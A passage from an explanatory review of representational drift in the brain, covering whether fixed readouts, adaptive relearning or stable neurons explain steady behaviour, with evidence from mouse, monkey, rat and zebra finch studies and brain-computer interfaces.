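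For this comparison, Deitch and colleagues pooled neurons from many animals into "pseudo-mice" with roughly ten times as many neurons per area as a real mouse. The grids were more stable when they included more neurons, so small samples probably make geometry look less stable than it is.

The grid contains no information about which neuron did what. Deitch and colleagues used this to compare grids from pseudo-mice that had no animals in common. A classifier could identify the visual area in one pseudo-mouse from the grids of another. Since two sets of mice can have matching grids without sharing any neurons, matching grids from two sessions in the same mouse can't be evidence that one set of weights would work for both.

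Deitch and colleagues decoded which piece of the movie was playing by finding the most similar stored population vector. Within a session, they stored the vectors from one showing and tested this fixed decoder on later showings. Its accuracy declined over minutes. To check recording quality across days, they refitted the decoder on the first half of each day's session and tested it on the second half. Its accuracy showed no consistent decline across days. The movie information was still available each day, but this doesn't show that an old readout could have used it. They say that stable relationships would fit either drift in the null space or a downstream reader that compensates.

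Geometry can also be less stable than this. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, reanalyzed recordings from mouse visual cortex and found that the similarity matrices from different sessions correlated at about 0.4. They describe the change as an overall rotation in which the responses to different stimuli keep their relative positions. A correlation of 0.4 is low enough that those positions could have moved considerably, although noise must account for some of the shortfall. The more informative result is that the correlation was nearly the same however far apart the sessions were, so the geometry did not keep deteriorating over time.

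In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters and colleagues report that the change between sessions in the figure-eight maze recordings was also consistent with an orthogonal transformation, a rotation that may include a mirror reflection. Such a change preserves the relations between the population vectors for different places, even as each vector becomes unrecognizable.

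The same data provide some evidence against the fixed-readout view. If the part of the activity that encodes position stayed fixed while the rest drifted, the similarity between sessions should eventually level off above zero. Peters and colleagues added such a floor to their exponential curve, but the fitted floor was only about 0.03 and adding it didn't improve the fit. The longest gap was 47 days, so complete turnover is an extrapolation. Noise could still hide a small stable component, but it would have to account for very little of the activity.

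### Realigned activity in motor cortex

Reports of stable motor signals can seem to support a fixed readout directly. In the best-known report, *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) decoded monkeys' movements for up to two years with a decoder fitted on one day. Six monkeys moved a handle from the center of a circle to one of several targets, usually eight, around it. Electrodes recorded from the primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, or an area that receives touch and position signals from the body.

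The researchers applied the old decoder to signals they had aligned across days, rather than to the recorded activity itself. For each day, they first used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns in which neurons most strongly vary together, to reduce the activity in primary motor cortex to ten signals. They then lined up trials with the same target on two different days, moment by moment. Finally, they used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of each day's signals that made the two days as similar as possible.

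After alignment, similarity between days in one monkey's primary motor cortex was 93% of the similarity within a day, compared with 38% without alignment. The old decoder predicted hand velocity from the aligned signals almost as well as a decoder fitted that same day. In an example from the premotor cortex, a classifier fitted and tested on the same day identified the upcoming target on 73% of trials. On a different day, it was right on 54% of trials with aligned signals and 23% with the raw activity. Guessing among the eight targets would be right on 12.5% of trials.

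Was the decoder fixed? In one sense it was, because its weights on the ten signals never changed. But the complete readout, from neurons to hand velocity, includes the steps before the decoder:

y = v · (M P r)

Here r is the recorded activity, P reduces it to ten signals, M aligns those signals with the first day's, and v contains the decoder's fixed weights. P and M differ from day to day, so each neuron's effective weight does too. In the two-neuron example, the alignment would turn (0, 4) and (−4, 0) back into (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the old readout would work again. This decoder is realigned each day, so it can work despite drift that would make a fixed decoder fail.

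Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that their method would compensate for any linear change in the brain's own signals as well as for changes in which neurons the electrodes picked up, and that it is hard to say how likely such a change in the brain is. But the method can't make every signal look stable, since alignment worked much less well when they distorted one day's signals nonlinearly. Their result is good evidence that the activity follows the same course through each movement for years, up to a linear transformation.

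The decoders' poor performance on raw activity is not good evidence against a fixed readout either. Much of the change in these recordings came from turnover in the neurons near each electrode. The monkey's spinal cord receives input from motor neurons whether or not an electrode is recording them. A fixed decoder can therefore fail because the electrodes are recording different neurons, even though the brain's own readout has lost none of its inputs.

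Alignment implies little about a shared readout, as its use across different animals shows. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* describes using the same two methods to align motor cortex activity between pairs of monkeys doing the same reaching task. One monkey's readout has no connections to another monkey's neurons, so similar activity after alignment cannot mean that the same weights would work for both.

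Faillace, Go and colleagues (2025) have since applied this approach to the hippocampus in a conference abstract, *Single neuron representational drift in CA1 can be explained by aligning stable low dimensional manifolds*. They again realigned the activity before decoding, and could decode the position of mice running around a circular track across days, environments and animals. They could also use the alignment to predict how the tuning of individual cells would change, including cells they had left out when computing it. If this result holds up, drift in CA1 is coordinated across neurons and can be described by a fairly small number of quantities. That would make drift easier for an adaptive readout to follow, but the result gives no reason to think a fixed readout would keep working.

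### Old maps and new sessions in the hippocampus

Recordings from the hippocampus have also tested the view more directly. In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon recorded from five mice over 32 days while the animals explored six enclosures built from Lego. Two enclosures were familiar and had clearly different shapes, and the other four had shapes in between. Each day, the researchers recorded for 20 minutes while a mouse explored one enclosure, and the mouse then spent unrecorded time in the familiar ones.

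Hippocampal maps of two very different places tend to be unrelated from the start and stay that way, so there is no relation between them for drift to disturb. The in-between shapes avoided this problem because the maps of the six enclosures partly resembled one another. The maps changed abruptly about halfway between the two familiar shapes, so the enclosures fell into two groups.

As in earlier studies, maps of the same enclosure grew less alike over time. To compare this change with the difference between contexts, Keinath and colleagues plotted each session as a point in two dimensions, with similar sessions close together. In all five mice, the direction from early to late sessions was nearly perpendicular to the direction from one context to the other, at angles between 84.7 and 99.7 degrees. The maps of the two familiar enclosures drifted in similar directions, 4 to 24 degrees apart.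 In simulations, only drift that accumulated in the same way in every enclosure reproduced the whole pattern, which corresponds to adding (3, 3) to both conditions. When drift accumulated separately in each enclosure, the points spread outward from the center.

Such a chart reduces the activity of hundreds of neurons to two dimensions and is designed to preserve only the order of the similarities between sessions. Two changes that look perpendicular on the chart may not be perpendicular in the full activity, so a right angle there doesn't establish that w · Δr = 0.

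The decoding result is more convincing. The researchers stored the maps from six consecutive daily sessions, one per enclosure. They then compared every other session with all six maps, without refitting or realigning them, and guessed the enclosure whose map matched best. Accuracy remained high for both the exact enclosure and which of the two groups it belonged to, even when the tested session was at least 19 days from the stored maps. Over the same interval, the correlation with the best-matching map fell significantly, so the code had drifted. Accuracy did not decline significantly, although five mice are too few to exclude a modest decline.

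If the same neurons enter every comparison, each stored map acts as a set of fixed weights, and choosing the best match is much like computing six weighted sums and taking the largest. This is more forgiving than one sum with a fixed cutoff, because a loss that affects all six sums equally doesn't change which is largest. In one version of the analysis, the researchers used only the active cells that they could identify in both of the sessions being compared, whereas a downstream neuron can't choose its inputs afresh for each comparison. But a second version kept all the cells, treated the missing ones as silent, and worked as well.

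The decoder had another advantage over a neuron in the brain. It compared whole maps, built from 20 minutes of activity and the mouse's known position, whereas an animal would need to recognize a place within seconds. So the study shows that old weights can still contain usable information about context after nearly three weeks, but not that they would be good enough to guide behavior.

McGill University, where the team works, described the result as allowing the brain to keep track of where the mouse is without extra work. This claim goes beyond the data, because nobody recorded a downstream area to see how it used the signal. The university also acknowledged that the pattern might hold only for similar environments. If drift adds much the same activity to every map, the differences between those maps remain, but drift might not add the same activity to the map of a very different place.

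Keinath and colleagues found that cells with a clearer pattern of activity across the six shapes also tended to have more stable maps weeks apart, even after they matched the cells for firing rate. Some of the drift may therefore have been harmless to a readout of context, because it happened mostly in cells that carry little information about context and would have small weights in the readout.

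### When a fixed decoder fails

Fixed decoders have done worse in parietal cortex, losing accuracy as the interval grew. Rule and colleagues also found that drift there does not stay within the null space. The hippocampal result therefore shows what a drifting code can do, but it may not generalize to other areas or signals.

However, a decoder's failure does not prove that the brain's own readout would fail, because many sets of weights can fit one day of data. If the original example had a third neuron, with activity of 4 in condition A and −4 in condition B, a researcher could fit a perfect decoder that uses only this neuron, with weights (0, 0, 1). A readout with weights (1, −1, 0) would work equally well on the first day. If the third neuron later stopped responding, the decoder would become useless, but the readout would still return 4 and −4.

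A better test would be to fit the decoder to several days of recordings spread over weeks, freeze it, and then test it on later, held-out days, using neurons that could be tracked throughout. Fitting to several days would favor weights that remain useful as the code changes, if such weights exist. To test a decoder of the animal's goal, the experiment would also need to vary the goal separately from the cue and the movement. Otherwise the decoder could succeed by using a stable movement signal even if the goal signal drifted.

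## The view that the readout keeps relearning

If a readout loses accuracy because its weights are out of date, the brain could use an adaptive readout, which updates its weights as the code changes. The synapses onto a downstream neuron would strengthen or weaken a little each day, so the neuron's output would stay the same even as its inputs changed. An animal could then keep the same goal for months while a researcher's decoder, with weights fixed on the first day, gradually stopped detecting that goal.

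Rule and colleagues compared this view with the fixed readout, using the recordings from parietal cortex. They measured how much accuracy a single set of weights loses over many days, and how much the weights would have to change to recover it.

### One set of weights for many days

The researchers decoded the mouse's position in the maze, its speed and the direction it was facing, which are harder to decode than a choice between left and right. When they fitted and tested a linear decoder on the same day, its average error for position was about 47 centimeters, compared with about 150 centimeters for chance. The error for speed was also less than half the chance level. The result for facing direction was less clear, with an average error of 14 degrees compared with 20 to 30 for chance.

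To compare days, they followed between 101 and 146 neurons in each of four mice, over spans of 7 to 15 days. Decoders fitted on a single day lost accuracy over this period, but perhaps only because they happened to rely on unstable neurons. The researchers therefore looked for a single set of weights that would work on every day, by minimizing

total error = Σ_d |x_d − w · r_d|²

Here x_d is the mouse's true position on day d, r_d is the population vector, and the sum runs over every moment of every session. The weights w have no day subscript because the same weights must work for the whole period.

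In all four mice, such a decoder recovered the mouse's position and movement fairly accurately, though slightly and reliably less well than decoders fitted separately to each day. This is better than the single-day decoders suggested, but the fit used data from every session in the period. A readout in the brain would have to find these weights before the later days arrived.

Rule and colleagues compared this performance with what random drift would allow. They took a mouse's real activity from the first day and simulated a position signal as a weighted sum of that activity plus noise. They then changed the weights at random from one simulated day to the next, by an amount that made decoders go out of date as fast as they did in the real data. A single decoder fitted to all the simulated days did much worse than one fitted to all the real days. Real drift must therefore leave more of the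 old code usable than random drift does.

One possible reason is that real drift occurs along only some of the available directions. The researchers could match the real decoder's performance in three of the four mice by confining the simulated drift to between 14 and 26 directions, about a fifth of the total. They do not rule out other explanations.

They also measured the direction of the drift. For each place in the maze, they calculated the change in average activity between consecutive sessions. They compared this change with the coding dimensions for position, along which activity changes as the mouse moves through the maze, and with the directions in which activity varies from trial to trial at the same place. On a scale where 0 is the average for a random direction and 1 is perfect alignment with the strongest direction in each set, drift scored 0.15 for the coding dimensions and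 0.36 for trial-to-trial variation.

The higher score helps explain why a single decoder did so well. A readout that tolerates ordinary variation between trials should also tolerate some drift in the same directions. However, the lower score was still above chance in every mouse, since random drift would rarely have scored more than about 0.1. Some of the drift therefore alters the readout's output, which is why Rule and colleagues conclude that it would eventually ruin any fixed set of weights. That conclusion extrapolates from about two weeks of recordings, but they observed the loss of accuracy within that time directly.

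### How much relearning would be enough

Between one set of weights for all days and a new set every day lies a range of compromises. Rule and colleagues explored it by giving each day its own weights, w_d, and adding a penalty for changing them:

cost = (1 − λ) Σ_d |x_d − w_d · r_d|² + λ Σ_d |w_{d+1} − w_d|²

The first sum is the decoding error and the second is the amount of change between sessions. When λ is 0, change isn't penalized, so each day gets its best weights. As λ approaches 1, change is penalized so heavily that the weights stay the same throughout.

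Accuracy improved quickly once the weights could change a little. A change of about 12 to 25% per session was enough to match decoders fitted separately to each day. This figure is a useful estimate of how much relearning is needed because it does not depend on any theory of how synapses learn. The estimate is optimistic, however, because the weights for all the days are fitted together, so Monday's weights can be chosen using Friday's activity.

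### A rule that follows the drift

A real synapse has to change with only the information available at the time. To see whether that could work, the researchers used the least-mean-squares rule, which Rule and colleagues credit to Widrow and Hoff (1960). At each moment, the readout computes its output, w · r. The error is the target minus this output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error and to the activity of the neuron it belongs to:

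w ← w + η · error · r

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Because the correction is multiplied by r, the most active neurons, which contributed most to the output, get the largest corrections. A silent neuron's weight does not change.

The readout from the previous section has weights (1, −1) and should return 4 in condition A. Drift has changed the activity in that condition from (4, 0) to (4, 1), so the output is now 4 − 1 = 3, and the error is 1. With η = 0.05, the correction is 0.05 × 1 × (4, 1) = (0.2, 0.05), and the new weights are (1.2, −0.95). The same activity now gives 4.8 − 0.95 = 3.85. One step has removed 85% of the error, and another would bring the output to about 3.98.

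The correction also introduces an error in condition B, which still evokes (0, 4). The output should be −4, but the new weights return −3.8. The next trial in condition B will correct this error and slightly disturb the output for A. If both conditions keep occurring, the weights settle over many trials on values that work for both.

The learning rate, η, can also be too low or too high. For activity (4, 1), each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 17η, where 17 is 4² + 1². If η is 0.001, a step removes less than 2% of the error, and fast drift would add error faster than the steps remove it. If η is 0.12, the output overshoots so far that the error grows with every step.

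Rule and colleagues fitted starting weights to the first two sessions from one mouse and then let the rule update them at every imaging sample, about five times a second. The decoder deteriorated over the following days without these updates, but with them its error in locating the mouse stayed at about 47 centimeters, within 3% of the error of the decoder fitted to all the days. The error rose slightly at the start of each day, as one would expect if the code had shifted since the last session.

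The weights changed by about 10% per day across the four mice. When the researchers applied the rule to their simulated random drift, the weights had to change by 93% per day to match this performance, and at 10% per day the decoder did worse than chance. The structure in real drift therefore helps an adaptive readout as well as a fixed one, because the adaptive readout has less to relearn.

A cortical neuron receives at least ten times as many inputs as the model did, and with more inputs each weight should need to change less. Pooling 1,238 cells from several mice reduced the necessary change to below 4% per day. This may underestimate the change needed in a single brain, where neurons might drift together in a way that neurons from different mice cannot.

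Changes of this size seem possible, because connections between cortical neurons form and disappear over hours to days. But Rule and colleagues also cite studies in which changes at cortical synapses looked purely random. Random changes in a readout's weights would add errors, which learning would have to correct along with the drift. So a high rate of synaptic change is not by itself evidence that readouts are relearning.

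### Where the error signal comes from

In these simulations, the target was the mouse's true position, speed or direction, which the virtual-reality system recorded. The main difficulty with the view is that the brain has no such record, so the least-mean-squares rule can work there only if something else supplies the right answer or a good substitute.

The task is one possible source of the corrections a readout would need to keep relearning. In a maze with two choices, the mouse can work out the correct turn from whether it was rewarded. If it turned left and got milk, the target was left, and if it got nothing, the target was right. About 200 trials a day would provide about 200 corrections. For a readout of position, what the mouse sees as it runs could provide them.

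But this feedback arrives only while the animal is doing the task. The parietal mice started each day near perfect, so their old weights must have stayed good enough overnight. If drift continues during a break of several weeks, the old weights might no longer be good enough. If this feedback were the only source of correction, performance should then be poor on the first trials after the break and recover quickly.

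Another brain area could also supply the target. Rule and colleagues suggest that neural circuits continually receive two kinds of error signal, one for mismatches between the brain's representation and the outside world and one for mismatches between what one circuit predicts and what another does. This is a hypothesis, and they call for experiments to look for such signals. The second kind could let an area with a stable code correct a drifting one. However, two areas that correct only each other can drift together. Their outputs would always agree, so the error would stay at zero even if both were wrong. To prevent this, at least one of them needs independent information about the outside world.

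The last candidate is the readout's own activity. If its output was right yesterday and the code has changed only slightly, today's output is nearly right and can serve as an approximate target. Several models use a version of this idea. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) cites simulations by Acker and colleagues (2019) in which synapses onto a readout reorganized without reward or error feedback. This reduced the damage from random rewiring, and the paper infers that it would probably reduce the damage from drift as well. In the model in *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, an output neuron with changeable synapses could still decode a memory after the group of neurons that stored it had drifted.

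### Self-healing codes

In *Self-healing codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2022) worked out how a readout could use its own output in this way. They combined two processes that experiments have found in the brain. Hebbian learning strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Homeostasis slowly regulates a neuron to keep properties such as its average firing rate near a set level.

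In the simulation, 100 input neurons encode an animal's position on a circular track. Each fires when the animal is near a preferred place, and these places change over time until nothing of the original code remains. A readout neuron receives input from all 100 neurons and initially fires at one place on the track.

With fixed weights, the readout neuron fires less and less as its inputs drift, but it keeps its preferred place. It fires only when many inputs are active together, and inputs that stop being active at one place are unlikely to become active together at another. Homeostasis alone can compensate for a small loss of input by making the neuron more sensitive. Once a large share of the inputs has changed, however, the more sensitive neuron begins to respond at a new, random place.

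The self-healing version uses the loss of activity to switch on Hebbian learning. In slightly simplified form, the weights change according to

Δw ∝ δ (⟨r y⟩ − w) − ρw

where y is the readout's output, r is the activity of the inputs, and ⟨r y⟩ is their product averaged over all positions. The last term is a slight, constant decay. The factor δ reflects how far the variation in the neuron's firing around the track has fallen below its set level. When the readout fires strongly at its preferred place and little elsewhere, δ is near zero and the weights hardly change.

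Suppose ten inputs fire at the preferred place and each adds 1 to the output there. If three of them move away, the output falls to 7 and learning begins. By then, other neurons have probably started to fire at that place. Because they fire at the same time as the readout, their synapses onto it strengthen, while the synapses from the three neurons that moved weaken. The output returns to about 10, and three more inputs can now move without lasting harm. If all ten had moved at once, the output would have fallen to 0, leaving no activity to guide learning.

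Rule and O'Leary changed the inputs one at a time and applied the learning rule after every fifth change. The readout neuron still fired at its original place after the whole input population had changed, even though no external signal indicated the correct place.

The correction is imperfect, and small errors add up. In longer simulations with 60 readout neurons and ten complete turnovers of the code, this form of learning shifted the neurons' preferred places toward a few that caused the most variation in the inputs. Making the neurons compete for activity kept these spread around the track, but some neurons could then swap preferred places. A swap hardly affects the population, but any cell receiving input from one of those two neurons would get the wrong location.

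The map lasted much longer when the readout neurons were also connected to one another, with connections that stored the original relationships among their activity. These connections acted as an internal model that filtered out activity patterns inconsistent with any real position. Rule and O'Leary kept them fixed after the initial training, so this version depends on some part of the brain not drifting, as well as on relearning. They point out that tuning is fairly stable in some circuits, including motor cortex.

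An internal model can still preserve the wrong answer. A circular track looks the same after any rotation, so the whole map can slowly rotate while the distances between places stay correct. The readout neurons remain consistent with one another, but each now fires at a different place. Rule and O'Leary found that this does not happen in the T-shaped maze, which lacks that symmetry. Consistency alone therefore protects a code only if no other arrangement is equally consistent.

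The model has practical limits. The readout has to be active often enough, through practice or through replay of past activity, to detect changes while they are small. It can tolerate inputs in which up to 30% of the variation is specific to the day, with a modest loss of stability. The parietal recordings are consistent with about 30%, so the actual figure may be close to the limit. The readout's own synapses can also change at random, by 1% a day in most of the simulations. Larger changes destabilize the basic version, although the one with an internal model could tolerate about 8%. Rule and O'Leary acknowledge that experiments have yet to confirm a central assumption, that a shortfall in a neuron's activity controls how fast its synapses learn.

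Training a neuron on its own output is also risky because it strengthens whatever the neuron already does. An article from CRM, a mathematics research center in Barcelona, describes this problem in a model by Cecchini and Roxin (2026). Neurons with more connections fire more often, Hebbian learning strengthens those connections further, and within a few steps the network gives the same output whatever the input. The researchers prevented this by giving each neuron inhibition in proportion to the strength of its excitatory inputs. The network then responded differently to different inputs and its memories lasted longer, but they still faded eventually. Rule and O'Leary likewise report that homeostasis must be strong enough to stop their network from learning its own mistakes.

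### Drifting assemblies

Self-healing codes let a readout follow a population that changes independently. In *Drifting Assemblies for Persistent Memory*, Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues (2020) propose a model in which the same learning processes hold the memory itself together. The model starts from a standard theory in which an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons, stores a memory. When part of the assembly becomes active, the connections activate the rest, and the animal recalls the whole memory. The theory assumes that the assembly's members stay the same.

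In the new model, neurons move between assemblies. Random activity or the random loss and growth of synapses occasionally weakens a neuron's connections to its assembly, and it joins another. Only a few neurons move at a time, so most of the assembly is still intact when a new neuron joins. The new neuron fires along with the others, so Hebbian learning strengthens its connections to them, to the neurons that bring input to the assembly, and to those that receive its output. Eventually none of the original neurons may be left, but the same input still leads to the same output.

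An assembly of 20 neurons might make a mouse freeze when it hears a certain tone. If one neuron leaves and another joins, the other 19 still respond to the tone and drive freezing, which is enough to train the new neuron. If 18 left between activations, the remaining two might be too few to trigger freezing, and the link between the tone and the response could be lost. The model therefore needs a gradual exchange of neurons and enough activity in between to repair the connections. Kalle Kossio and colleagues say the model can explain experimental results on how the neurons representing fear memories change over time.

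Its weak point is homeostasis. Without some restraint, Hebbian learning would make an assembly recruit more and more neurons, and the model prevents this by quickly scaling down the total strength of each neuron's connections. Manz and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics*, point out that in most experiments homeostasis is much slower than Hebbian learning, too slow to provide this restraint. (Memmesheimer was also an author of the original model.)

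They therefore built a version without fast homeostasis. It relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change in a synapse depends on the interval between spikes in the two neurons it connects. Spikes close together strengthen the synapse, while spikes slightly further apart weaken it. In a small assembly, most related spikes are close together, so the connections grow. In a large one, activity travels through longer chains of neurons and becomes less precisely timed, so weakening outweighs strengthening. This limits the size of the assemblies, which can still drift under some conditions. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but with at most 190 neurons per network, they are far from a test of it in the brain.

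Assemblies also model some memories better than others. Rule and O'Leary note that assemblies stabilize separate, all-or-nothing states, whereas position in a maze varies continuously. An assembly might suit a choice between a few distinct goals, but a signal for a goal's distance or value would need something closer to a self-healing code.

### Recalibrating brain-computer interfaces

Engineers who work on brain-computer interfaces face a practical version of the same problem. These interfaces record neural activity, often from the motor cortex, and use a decoder to turn it into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. Rule and O'Leary point out that the recorded signals routinely change and that engineers recalibrate the decoders during use. They suggest that the brain may do something similar to keep its stable and changing circuits in agreement.

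To calibrate such a decoder, engineers can ask a person to imagine moving a cursor to targets on a screen, then use the instructed movements as labels, or correct answers. In everyday use they have no labels, because the user's intention is what the decoder is supposed to estimate. The alignment method of Gallego and colleagues does not fully solve this problem, because it matched trials with the same target on different days and so required knowing the target.

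Methods that don't use labels rely on the overall pattern of activity. If the user makes a similar mix of movements every day, the full set of population vectors should have the same shape each day, even if drift has moved or rotated it. Rule and O'Leary cite one such method, adversarial domain adaptation, by Farshchian and colleagues. In this kind of method, engineers train one artificial network to transform today's activity and another to distinguish the result from the first day's activity. When the second network can no longer distinguish the two, the old decoder should work on the transformed activity.

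Whether this succeeds depends on how far the activity has drifted. Suppose the activity for moving right, up, left and down is (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4), four points evenly spaced around a circle. If drift rotates them by 30 degrees, the smallest rotation that restores the original pattern is 30 degrees back, which is correct. But if nobody uses the interface for a month and the rotation reaches 60 degrees, the smallest rotation that restores the pattern is another 30 degrees forward. All four points again fall exactly on the old positions, but each is now in its neighbor's place, so a user who wants to move right sends the cursor up.

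This is the same kind of failure as the turning map on the circular track. Frequent recalibration helps because it keeps each correction small. An uneven mixture of movements would also help because it would make the four points distinguishable. Occasional trials with known targets would remove the ambiguity altogether.

Recalibration shows that a readout can follow a changing signal if its weights keep changing, but it is weaker evidence that the brain does this. Some of the change that engineers correct is only turnover in the cells near the electrodes. The user can also see the cursor go off course and adjust, so some of the adaptation may happen in the user's brain rather than the decoder.

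### Keeping an observer's decoder up to date

When a researcher decodes an animal's goal without giving the animal feedback from the decoder, the animal has no reason to keep its neural activity readable by the decoder's weights. Its own readouts may be adjusting to the drift every day while the decoder stays the same. In that case, the decoder will become less accurate even though the animal pursues the same goal as before.

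The obvious remedy is to update the decoder too, but a mouse's goal is harder to label than its position. A camera can record the position, but researchers have to infer the goal from the mouse's behavior or the design of the experiment. Updating the decoder without labels avoids this problem, but a real change of goal can then look like drift.

Suppose a mouse can run for milk or for water, and on the day of calibration it seeks milk on 80% of trials. The population vectors then form a large cluster for milk and a small one for water. Some weeks later the mouse prefers water and seeks it on 80% of trials. An update that matches the overall pattern of activity to the first day will align the large water cluster with the old milk cluster. The decoder will therefore still classify 80% of trials as milk-seeking.

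The mouse's own readout need not make this mistake, because the mouse finds out whether it got what it wanted. The researcher could give the decoder an equivalent check by including trials on which the mouse's goal is known independently, for instance because the mouse has been kept short of water or allowed to drink its fill beforehand. These trials would have to be repeated for as long as the decoder is in use, and often enough that the code changes little between sets.

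## The view that stable neurons or areas carry the function

Relearning would be unnecessary if behavior depended only on neurons that do not drift. On this view, the neurons that change matter less to the task or do something else, such as helping the animal learn new things. A decoder for an animal's goal could then work for months with its original weights, as long as researchers had fitted it to the stable neurons.

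This is a special case of the fixed readout. Divide the population vector into the activity of stable neurons, s, and of drifting neurons, d. The output is

y = w_s · s + w_d · d

where w_s and w_d are the weights on the two groups. If every weight in w_d is zero, the drifting neurons can change in any way without affecting y. In the general case, the null space can involve every neuron a little. Here it includes everything that certain neurons do, so a researcher could in principle point to the cells that matter.

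A stable core of neurons might carry the function, keeping their tuning while others around them change. Alternatively, whole areas might be stable. For example, parietal cortex could drift while the motor areas that produce the movement stay the same.

### Two studies of birdsong

An adult male zebra finch sings a single learned song, with very little variation, for the rest of his life. The song depends on a premotor area called HVC (the letters are its full name). About half of HVC's premotor neurons are active during the song. Each of these fires in a short burst at a particular moment, and together the bursts form a continuous sequence. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, found that exciting HVC neurons mid-song made the bird skip back to the beginning. HVC therefore directly influences the song, which makes it a good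 place to test whether individual neurons are stable.

Two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether individual neurons in HVC keep the same activity while a bird's song stays the same. In *Unstable neurons underlie a stable learned behavior* (2016), Liberti, Markowitz and colleagues used head-mounted miniature microscopes to image HVC's excitatory output neurons in four birds for five days. By the fifth day, 94 of 234 cells (40%) showed a significant change in average activity during the song. Most still fired at the same moment in the song, but became more or less likely to do so. Some stopped firing during the song, and others started.

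Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018), in *Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior*, followed 339 neurons in eight birds for between 2 and 57 days. Of the 333 they could analyze, 321 (96%) fired the same number of bursts throughout. The timing of a typical burst varied between days by about 13 milliseconds, or 1.5% of the song's length, and did not move further from its starting point over time. Because calcium imaging is slow, the team checked whether it could have missed such changes. Scrambling only about 4% of the burst times made the data measurably different, which suggests that widespread changes would have been visible. However, most cells were followed for far less than 57 days, with an average of 12.

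The studies may disagree because they used different microscopes. Liberti and colleagues used one-photon imaging, which collects light from many depths, so several neurons can look like one. Katlowitz and colleagues used a two-photon microscope, which images a thin layer of tissue, and recognized cells by their shape and surroundings. They argue that blended signals and cells moving out of view made stable neurons look unstable in the earlier study. Only about a third of the cells in that study were visible on all five days.

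Cells slipping out of view can't fully explain the change, because the cells that stayed visible changed at least as much (41 of 77, or 53%). Liberti and colleagues also found that activity changed more overnight than during the day, then moved back toward the previous day's pattern as the day went on. A shifted microscope would not obviously produce this pattern. However, blended signals remain a serious possibility.

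The two studies also differed in social context. All of Katlowitz and colleagues' birds sang to a female, while most of Liberti and colleagues' sang alone. Singh Alvarado, Goffinet and colleagues (2021), in *Neural dynamics underlying birdsong practice and performance*, describe male finches as singing more variably when alone, which is usually taken to be practice, and more uniformly to a female, which is usually taken to be performance. Van der Veldt and colleagues reconcile the results by proposing that drift occurs mainly during practice and after sleep, and little during performance. But one of the four birds in Liberti and colleagues' 2016 study did sing to a female, and at least 32% of cells changed in every bird. One bird is weak evidence, but it counts against context as a complete explanation.

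The disagreement is also smaller than the two titles suggest. Both teams found stable burst timing but differed over how reliably and strongly the cells fired. If a neuron kept bursting at the same moment but in only half of the songs, Liberti and colleagues would count it as changed, while Katlowitz and colleagues might still count it as stable. However, Katlowitz and colleagues would have noticed cells falling silent, and they saw only four do so.

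Neither team separated the two main kinds of output neuron in HVC. One projects to the motor pathway that produces song, and the other to the basal ganglia, which help the bird learn and maintain song. *Intrinsic neuronal properties represent song and error in zebra finch vocal learning* raises the possibility that the cells projecting to the basal ganglia carry information about singing without being required for it. If those were the cells that drifted, both results could be right, and the view would have a clear example in its favor. Testing this would require two-photon imaging of each cell type while the same birds sang alone and to a female. Until then, Katlowitz and colleagues have the better evidence about single neurons, at least for song directed at a female.

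Even the 2016 study supports a version of the view. Six inhibitory neurons in HVC kept the same firing pattern for as long as the electrodes could follow them, which was weeks or months. Liberti and colleagues proposed that this stable inhibition determines when excitatory cells can fire, so individual excitatory cells can start or stop firing during the song without disturbing it.

### Motor cortex and striatum

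A finch has a circuit devoted to one song, whereas a mammal uses the same motor areas for many different movements. Evidence has been mixed on whether mammalian motor neurons are stable. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, a 2017 review, describes monkeys whose neurons varied in their tuning to reach direction even after the movement had become highly uniform. Other teams found less variation in a similar task. According to the review, noise strongly affects these tuning curves.

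A 2022 study avoided some of these problems by recording continuously for several weeks. Six rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat developed its own sequence of movements and then kept to it. Three rats had electrodes in motor cortex, and the other three had them in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper area involved in controlling learned movements. The firing of 446 neurons in motor cortex and 221 in the striatum consistently followed the task.

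The researchers compared each neuron's firing pattern across days and fitted an exponential decline, as Peters and colleagues did for the figure-eight maze. The median time constant, τ, was 37 days in motor cortex and 71 days in the striatum. The motor cortex value is close to the 33 days found in the maze, a result usually described as drift.

The two studies differ more in their predictions for later weeks. When the researchers fitted the rat data with a curve that could level off, similarity settled at about 0.6 in both areas, compared with close to zero in the maze study. The rat estimate came from neurons recorded for at least two weeks, so the claim that similarity stays at 0.6 for months is an extrapolation.

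Part of the decline in the rats probably came from slight changes in their forelimb movements over the weeks, although they performed the task as well as before. The more the movements changed between two days, the more neural activity changed. In simulated neurons that responded to movement in a fixed way, activity followed changes in movement about as closely as in the real data. The relation between neurons and movement may therefore have been even more stable than the time constants suggest.

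They also realigned the activity of 16 neurons across a week, using the method that Gallego and colleagues had applied to monkeys. Realignment did not make the activity more similar across days, which is what one would expect if the cells had hardly changed. The long-lasting patterns in the monkeys could therefore have come from stable neurons, though 16 cells are too few to be sure.

*Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (2017) likewise reports that the relation between movement and the firing of single neurons was stable for at least 20 days in both areas of the rat brain. But according to *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* (2026), it is unresolved whether individual neurons keep stable firing patterns across sessions.

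### Do some areas drift less than others?

If stable areas carry the function, drift should be slow in the areas closest to behavior. Van der Veldt and colleagues compared published studies and found roughly this pattern. Drift was fastest in the hippocampus, pronounced in association areas such as parietal cortex, and slower in early sensory and motor areas. They suggest that drift builds up with each step away from the senses or the muscles, because each area adds its own changes to those it receives from other areas.

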